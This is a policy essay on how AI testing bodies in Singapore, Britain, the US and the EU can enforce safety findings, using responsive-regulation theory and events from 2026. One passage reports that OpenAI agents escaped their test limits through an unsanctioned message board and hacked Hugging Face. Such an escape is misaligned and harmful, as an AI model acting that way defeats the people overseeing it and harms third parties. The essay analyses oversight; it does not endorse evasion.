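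An overseer with a promotional mandate can evidently publish bad news about named companies. IMDA is also willing to burden businesses other than foreign social networks. Tan told Parliament that a 2015 direction had banned telecoms companies from suddenly changing a customer's price or terms mid-contract, before the rule went into the industry's code. He was introducing a bill to let IMDA act as quickly against media companies.

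The comparison is suggestive, but the two fields differ in other ways. Child sexual abuse material is illegal and almost nobody defends it, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure an AI agent's reliability. Singapore may also expect more investment from AI than from social networks. If so, the promotional duty could explain why AI has no binding code, even though it hasn't stopped IMDA from speaking out where a code exists.

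In early 2026, users of X were using Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, to generate sexualised images of people without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) said IMDA was "engaging X". IMDA reported that X then took measures that included stopping Grok from producing such images. In *Speech by He Ting Ru On MDDI*, opposition MP He (2026) asked whether the government had punished the company at all.

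X's change counts as a consequence, and IMDA's power to fine the company over its social network may have helped cause it. Responsive regulation's enforcement pyramid is supposed to work this way, with regulators using persuasion while keeping a penalty in reserve. But a developer that doesn't run a large social network has less reason to worry about IMDA.

MPs have repeatedly asked when AI guidance will become enforceable. In February 2026, an MP asked how the government would audit AI models for compliance with its governance framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing, and pointed to the framework and AI Verify. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a move from the voluntary framework for agents to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors, and MDDI (2026) named no trigger. In July, the ministry listed the factors it would weigh: how people use the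 technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work.

Existing laws cover some harms from AI. MDDI (2026) cites a law against manipulated images of election candidates and police powers to disrupt AI-enabled scams. It also says guidelines can start as voluntary and give regulators "useful feedback" for later policy. The election law is good evidence that the government will impose binding rules when it can define a specific harm. The dangers that frontier testers look for, such as a model that deceives its users, are harder to define in a statute.

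Newer AI measures are still voluntary. In July IMDA asked chatbot providers to publish a plain-language "info card", which Teo compared to the label on a medicine. Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, two banks and Singapore Airlines were among those that said they intended to use the guidelines "as a reference" over the next 12 months, which is a modest commitment.

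By the autumn the government's tone had changed somewhat. In September Teo argued that civil aviation would never have grown without assurances of safety, and that AI would need similar arrangements "in time to come" (AsiaOne, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, 2026). In October she said Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). A month later her colleague Jasmin Lau still described safeguards for agents as something to develop with industry to support wider adoption (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

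### Influence or marketing

The best defence of Singapore's approach is that a small country has few alternatives. Singapore has about six million people, so a developer that disliked its rules could release a product there late or not at all. But if Singapore writes a test that engineers find useful, companies may adopt it in much larger markets that Singapore cannot regulate.

In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI. It covers benchmarks and simulated attacks, and builds on AI Verify, the starter kit and the sandbox, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. One purpose is to make results comparable, which would help buyers far more than 30 case studies that each used different tests. The standard would describe how to test, but someone would still have to require companies to run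 the tests and publish the results.

Critics can argue that these tools let a company advertise its responsibility at little cost. The Foundation's own materials give this criticism some support. The sandbox offers companies an "opportunity to showcase your effort", and accredited testers get introductions to possible customers. A company can fill in the AI Verify checklists itself, set its own thresholds and choose who sees the report.

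I would not dismiss the tools for that reason, since a hospital that tests its chatbot badly is still more likely to find a dangerous error than one that doesn't test it.

The criticism applies mainly to what outsiders can conclude from the tests. IMDA could address much of it without a new licensing system by requiring sandbox participants to report serious faults to the agency confidentially and publish them once fixed. Some companies would probably stay away, and their number would roughly indicate how many had joined mainly for the publicity.

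## Responsive regulation when a testing body has no binding powers

Singapore's IMDA persuaded X to stop Grok from producing sexualised images, but it also had the power to fine X over its social network. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that an overseer should combine the two, starting with persuasion, moving to penalties if a firm doesn't cooperate, and returning to persuasion once it does. UK AISI and the US centre can persuade, and sometimes publish, but another body has to impose any penalty.

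### Why persuasion needs a threat behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite thought that an overseer fails if it only punishes or only persuades. Punishing every fault wastes money on firms that would have complied anyway, and makes them resentful and secretive. If the overseer only persuades, less scrupulous firms will take advantage of it.

They explained the problem with a game. Suppose a developer and an overseer deal with each other repeatedly. Each time, the developer either fixes a flaw or ignores it, and the overseer either persuades or punishes. In this version, the numbers are invented and the developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

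| | Overseer persuades | Overseer punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fixes the flaw | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer ignores the flaw | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they meet only once, the developer does better by ignoring the flaw and the overseer does better by punishing, whatever the other does. They end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

Repeated rounds make cooperation possible. The overseer can play tit for tat, which means persuading in the first round and then copying the developer's previous move. A developer that ignores one flaw and fixes the next gets 5, then 0 when the overseer punishes it. If it fixes both, it gets 3 each time. When the developer values the next round at 90% of this one, fixing both flaws is worth 5.7 and ignoring the first is worth 5. The developer cooperates as long as it values the next round at more than two-thirds of this one.

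If the testing body cannot punish, the right-hand column no longer applies. The developer then gets 5 for ignoring each flaw and 3 for fixing it, however many times it deals with the testing body, so it will fix only the flaws it wanted to fix anyway.

Developers may have their own reasons to fix many of the flaws that a testing body finds. A developer whose model helps criminals can lose customers, so it might gain less from ignoring an embarrassing flaw that is easy to repair than from fixing it. The dozens of vulnerabilities that UK AISI has found are therefore weak evidence of how developers would respond to a finding that was expensive to act on, such as one that would mean a three-month delay.

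If access is voluntary, the developer can also play tit for tat. It can withhold its next model after a harsh report, and this threat puts pressure on the tester to soften its findings.

### The enforcement pyramid and its outside guards

An overseer also needs penalties of differing severity. If its only penalty is to close a firm down, it can't credibly threaten to do so over a minor fault, because everyone knows politicians wouldn't allow it. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore proposed an enforcement pyramid. Their example for a licensed industry rises from persuasion through a warning letter, a civil penalty and a criminal penalty to suspension and finally loss of the licence. The base is wide because most cases should end with persuasion. They thought that a severe penalty at the top would make persuasion more effective, and that the overseer would rarely have to impose it.

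Responsive regulation doesn't work if firms expect the overseer never to escalate to stronger enforcement. The Office of Thrift Supervision could issue formal orders and made 545 findings at Washington Mutual, but the bank had little reason to fear an order over its lending.

The theory also carries a risk of capture, which Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged. Officials have a lot of discretion under it and are expected to build good relationships with the firms they oversee. As a safeguard, they proposed bringing public-interest groups into the process. A group would see what the overseer sees, take part in the negotiations, and have the same right as the overseer to take a firm to court. Groups would compete for the role, so that another could replace one that had grown too close to the industry.

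For AI, this could mean letting an outside research group read UK AISI's unpublished reports and object if officials accept a weak fix. Some reports explain how to carry out an attack, so the group would need vetted staff and secure premises. Developers might also share less if they knew a campaigning organisation would read the results. That concern is serious while developers give access voluntarily, but much weaker if the law requires them to.

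### What happened when researchers tested the theory

Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested the tit-for-tat part of the theory in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009). They used a survey of large Australian businesses about their dealings with the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. They examined whether the commission had been lenient with cooperative firms and tough with resistant ones, and whether firms treated this way then had better attitudes and complied more.

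Nielsen and Parker found limited evidence that the commission behaved this way in practice, and only a small amount of evidence that firms' behaviour improved where it did. Firms were describing their own conduct, and the commission had not chosen at random which firms to treat toughly, so the true effect could be stronger than the weak relationship in the survey, or there could be no effect.

A study of the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority suggests one reason the theory is hard to apply. Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk (2009) found that the authority's inspectors disagreed about how strictly to treat the same situation, and that firms tended to experience inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors meant to be. Tit for tat works only if the firm understands which of its actions brought the penalty, and that is difficult if two inspectors would have reacted differently.

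Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite got a more encouraging result from Australian nursing homes in 1994. Compliance improved after visits from inspectors who expressed disapproval while still treating managers with respect, but not after visits from inspectors who stigmatised managers or who simply tolerated faults. Braithwaite was testing his own theory, but the result is relevant to a body whose main tool is disapproval, since it suggests that a tester could criticise a developer openly without destroying the relationship.

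All these overseers had legal powers, so the studies are weak evidence about whether tit for tat works better than other ways of using those powers, and no evidence that persuasion works without them.

### A pyramid for an AI testing body

Suppose testers find that a simple trick defeats a new model's safeguards against helping hackers. An enforcement pyramid for AI might have six levels of response. In the table, a body "borrows" a level if another part of government could act on its findings.

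| Rung | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback | Holds | Holds |
| Advice on fixes | Holds | Holds |
| Named publication | Holds | Holds, but the White House can stop it |
| Referral to a regulator or minister | Borrows | Borrows |
| Exclusion from government purchasing | Lacks | Borrows |
| Legal order to halt | Lacks | Borrows, on doubtful legal authority |

Both bodies do most of their work through **private feedback and advice**. According to the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by January 2026, and the industry was using its findings to strengthen safeguards. The government's speaker called close collaboration with developers the best way to proceed. Collaboration is probably the best way to start, since a developer can often repair a safeguard faster than officials could draft an order.

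**Named publication** is the strongest measure that either body can take on its own. It does some harm to the developer's reputation, but the tester may also lose its access. A less risky variant, which MPs asked for in 2024, would be to name the developers that didn't submit their models. This would reveal no secrets and require no judgement about a model, and officials could begin immediately without a new law.

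**Referral** works only if another body has the power to act. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that UK AISI's role is to build evidence to inform government decisions, and that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. A hospital regulator, for example, can act against a hospital that uses a faulty chatbot, but may have no power over the company that trained the model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that ministers also took powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to deal with chatbots that had fallen outside regulation. Neither route clearly covers a developer that ignores a warning about an unreleased model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) listed the limits of regulatory action among the problems with existing protections.

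Exclusion from government purchasing could be a useful intermediate penalty, because it hurts a developer without taking its products away from everyone else. UK AISI can't impose it, but departments could decide not to buy a model that had failed its tests. The American government has shown how severe this penalty can be, though not in response to a failed test. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. The defence secretary announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A developer could reasonably conclude that political disputes threaten its government sales more than unsafe models do.

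**A legal order to halt** is the top of the pyramid. The American government used something close to it on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 didn't return until 30 June. The order followed about a day of contacts between executives and officials, which began when Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

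Rasser argues that the United States has blunt emergency tools but no trusted process for judging a model or choosing a proportionate remedy. The legal basis for the government's action was also uncertain, because it relied on export law although the software never left American servers. An Anthropic customer sued within two weeks.

The June order fits Ayres and Braithwaite's warning about relying on a single drastic penalty. Developers learned that the government could stop a model, but not what they had to do to avoid it, so the order gave them more reason to please senior officials than to fix particular flaws. Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with clear emergency powers and safeguards against capture. A bill introduced in July would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would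 need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would give shutdowns a firmer legal basis without adding milder measures.

### Whether pressure can replace the top

A testing body that cannot impose penalties may still benefit from a developer's fear of bad publicity or future laws. Britain has relied on the fear of future laws since 2023, when Viscount Camrose said that a refusal to follow the government's advice would be evidence for making a rule.

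The public would support a stronger overseer. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) cites Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of people backed an independent AI regulator. But people who want a regulator can keep using the same chatbot, so a poll result puts no pressure on a developer until customers or politicians act on it. Anthropic held back another model later in September at the White House's request, despite press reports about Mythos 5.1, which suggests that a government's displeasure outweighs bad publicity in another country.

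The threat of legislation has a better record, since developers signed the American testing agreements of 2024 and 2026 when binding rules seemed possible. The timing doesn't prove that the threat caused the agreements, but it fits the theory well.

The threat of a new law only works if developers believe it. In the table above, the developer's payoff is 2 higher if it ignores a flaw than if it fixes it. If a new law would lower that payoff by 40, refusing to fix the flaw has to raise the chance of the law by at least five percentage points for the threat to deter the developer, since 5% of 40 is 2. A single refusal may not influence Parliament that much.

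A law is also a poor way to respond to one company's behaviour. It applies to the developers that cooperated as well as to the one that refused, and Parliament won't quickly repeal it if the offender improves. Tit for tat requires the overseer to punish the right firm and then forgive it, so the threat of a law probably works better on an industry than on a single developer.

British ministers have not made the threat of binding rules easy to believe. They promised such rules in January 2025 but had not produced them by the end of 2026. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers rejected a proposed ban on superintelligence in September but left open narrower measures on national security. Two weeks later, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions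 under consideration". That is vague, but it meant developers couldn't rule out any intervention.

American politicians have tried a voluntary alternative. In October 2026 the White House and some leading developers published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had suggested that industry and government might agree on a body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine and expel brokers, and a government agency supervises it. Ayres and Braithwaite also favoured letting firms write some of their own rules, provided the state could enforce them.

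### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would build much of the missing pyramid in law. In *Guardrails for growth* it identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds
2. no statutory power to get access to models
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and use inside the company before release
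5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

Half of these (the second, third, fifth, sixth and tenth) concern what the state can find out. This emphasis is sensible because an overseer can't respond to a fault it doesn't know about. Statutory access would also remove the developer's ability to punish the tester, which a power to fine would not do by itself.

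The first gap, the lack of a threshold, is easy to overlook but affects all the others. Without a threshold, officials have to argue from scratch each time about whether a result is bad enough to justify the next step, and developers can't tell what would trigger it, as in the American order of June. A threshold might, for example, bar companies from releasing a model that can complete a particular simulated attack unless its safeguards withstand a set number of hours of expert testing. It would need frequent revision because models' hacking abilities are improving quickly.

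The fourth gap lies outside what UK AISI now routinely does. According to a letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The harm happened during OpenAI's own testing, so an inspection just before public release would have been too late to prevent it.

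The power to halt deployment works only for models that the developer still controls. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it ran on servers the company controlled, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. This explains the eighth gap and also limits the whole plan, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models and British officials have little influence over those companies.

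The list includes few measures between gathering information and halting deployment. The main one is liability, though the committee also suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which could carry fines. If Parliament created the power to halt deployment but no smaller penalties, ministers would probably hesitate to use it against a popular product, and developers would expect that hesitation.

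### Who should hold the powers

The committee wanted a regulator separate from UK AISI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had similarly argued that UK AISI should be an independent technical body without regulatory powers. The campaign group ControlAI instead wants UK AISI to become the regulator and enforce safety standards for frontier models.

Separating testing from enforcement lets developers speak more frankly to testers, who can't fine them, and it spares testers the legal work of enforcement. But in Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, the regulator who persuades can also escalate to penalties. When a different body does the punishing, the threat works only if the developer believes that the tester's bad findings will reach that body.

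A regulator that depends on another body for information often doesn't get it. The US deposit insurer had a strong interest in Washington Mutual's safety, but it needed the Office of Thrift Supervision's permission to examine the bank more closely. A separate AI regulator would have the same trouble if UK AISI could choose which findings to pass on, because the testers might keep quiet to protect a good relationship with a developer. Parliament could avoid this by requiring UK AISI to refer any result above a set threshold to the regulator within a fixed number of days. Staff could then tell the developer that they had no choice. The regulator would still need its own technical experts, or it would depend on UK AISI for every judgement.

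### Jonathan Reynolds's reply

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law of this kind on 6 December 2026, less than three weeks after the committee published its report. He told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that the danger was that Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He added that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he based his position on the fact that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and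 China.

The committee accepts the last point, writing in its report that American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Both points can be true, since a country can regulate what a foreign company sells there without controlling what it builds at home. Countries have regulated imported food and cars this way for decades.

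Reynolds's warning combines British businesses' and consumers' access to the newest models with UK AISI's access to models for testing before release. Officials fear that a new regulator would endanger this testing, according to a Guardian report relayed by Constantin.

The events of 2026 show that Britain can lose both early testing access and the models themselves without passing a law. The American order of 12 June covered every foreign customer, so it cut British users off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that four days later a minister told the Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. Good relations with Anthropic had won the testers early access but couldn't keep the models available. By July the US administration was dictating which companies could use new models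 from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI.

Reynolds could answer that a law would add a second danger. If one had been in force in September, Britain would have demanded that Anthropic hand over a model while the United States was asking it not to, and Anthropic might have chosen not to release the model in Britain. I find this the most convincing part of his case. A British law would need to deal with such conflicts, perhaps by accepting American test results when Washington insisted on testing first.

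The form of the law also affects whether UK AISI gets early access to models. The easiest requirement for Parliament to impose would be testing as a condition of sale in Britain. A developer could then launch in America first and submit the model to British testers weeks later. UK AISI would have guaranteed access to the model, but the developer would have less reason to offer it earlier. Parliament could reduce that risk by keeping the voluntary agreements and reserving the legal power for developers that refuse, as Ayres and Braithwaite would want.

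California offers some evidence on whether developers abandon places that regulate them. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines for violations. Those developers still operate and sell there. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that in November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom promoted expert recommendations that included a "kill switch" for dangerous releases. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California implements the law to affect AI governance worldwide. But the comparison helps Byrne only a little, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California and the Act doesn't make them submit models for approval.

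Reynolds didn't mention that his statement also weakened UK AISI's leverage over developers. Fear of legislation was the closest thing the institute had to a final sanction, and a senior minister had now said publicly that legislating would hurt Britain. Developers therefore had less to fear from rejecting an expensive recommendation on 7 December than they had a week earlier. Days before Reynolds's statement, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm, so developers were hearing different things from different parts of the British state.

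### The European Union's longer ladder

The European Union has the powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval before releasing them.

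The AI Office's powers resemble the enforcement pyramid fairly closely. It can hold talks with a developer, demand documents, and require access to a model so its experts can evaluate it. The Commission can accept a developer's promises and make them binding. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

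Four months is too short to judge how willing the AI Office is to escalate enforcement. Investigations take time, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Europe is a better test of Reynolds's claim. Most leading American developers stayed when the duties took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused. In 2024 it had said it would withhold some Llama models from the European Union because regulators there were unpredictable, though that dispute was mainly about data protection.

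This suggests that a law is more likely to delay some products or keep them out of a country than to end all access to frontier models. But Britain's economy is only about a fifth the size of the European Union's, so developers would give up less by leaving. A British law that closely followed European requirements would add little to their costs and give them much less reason to leave.
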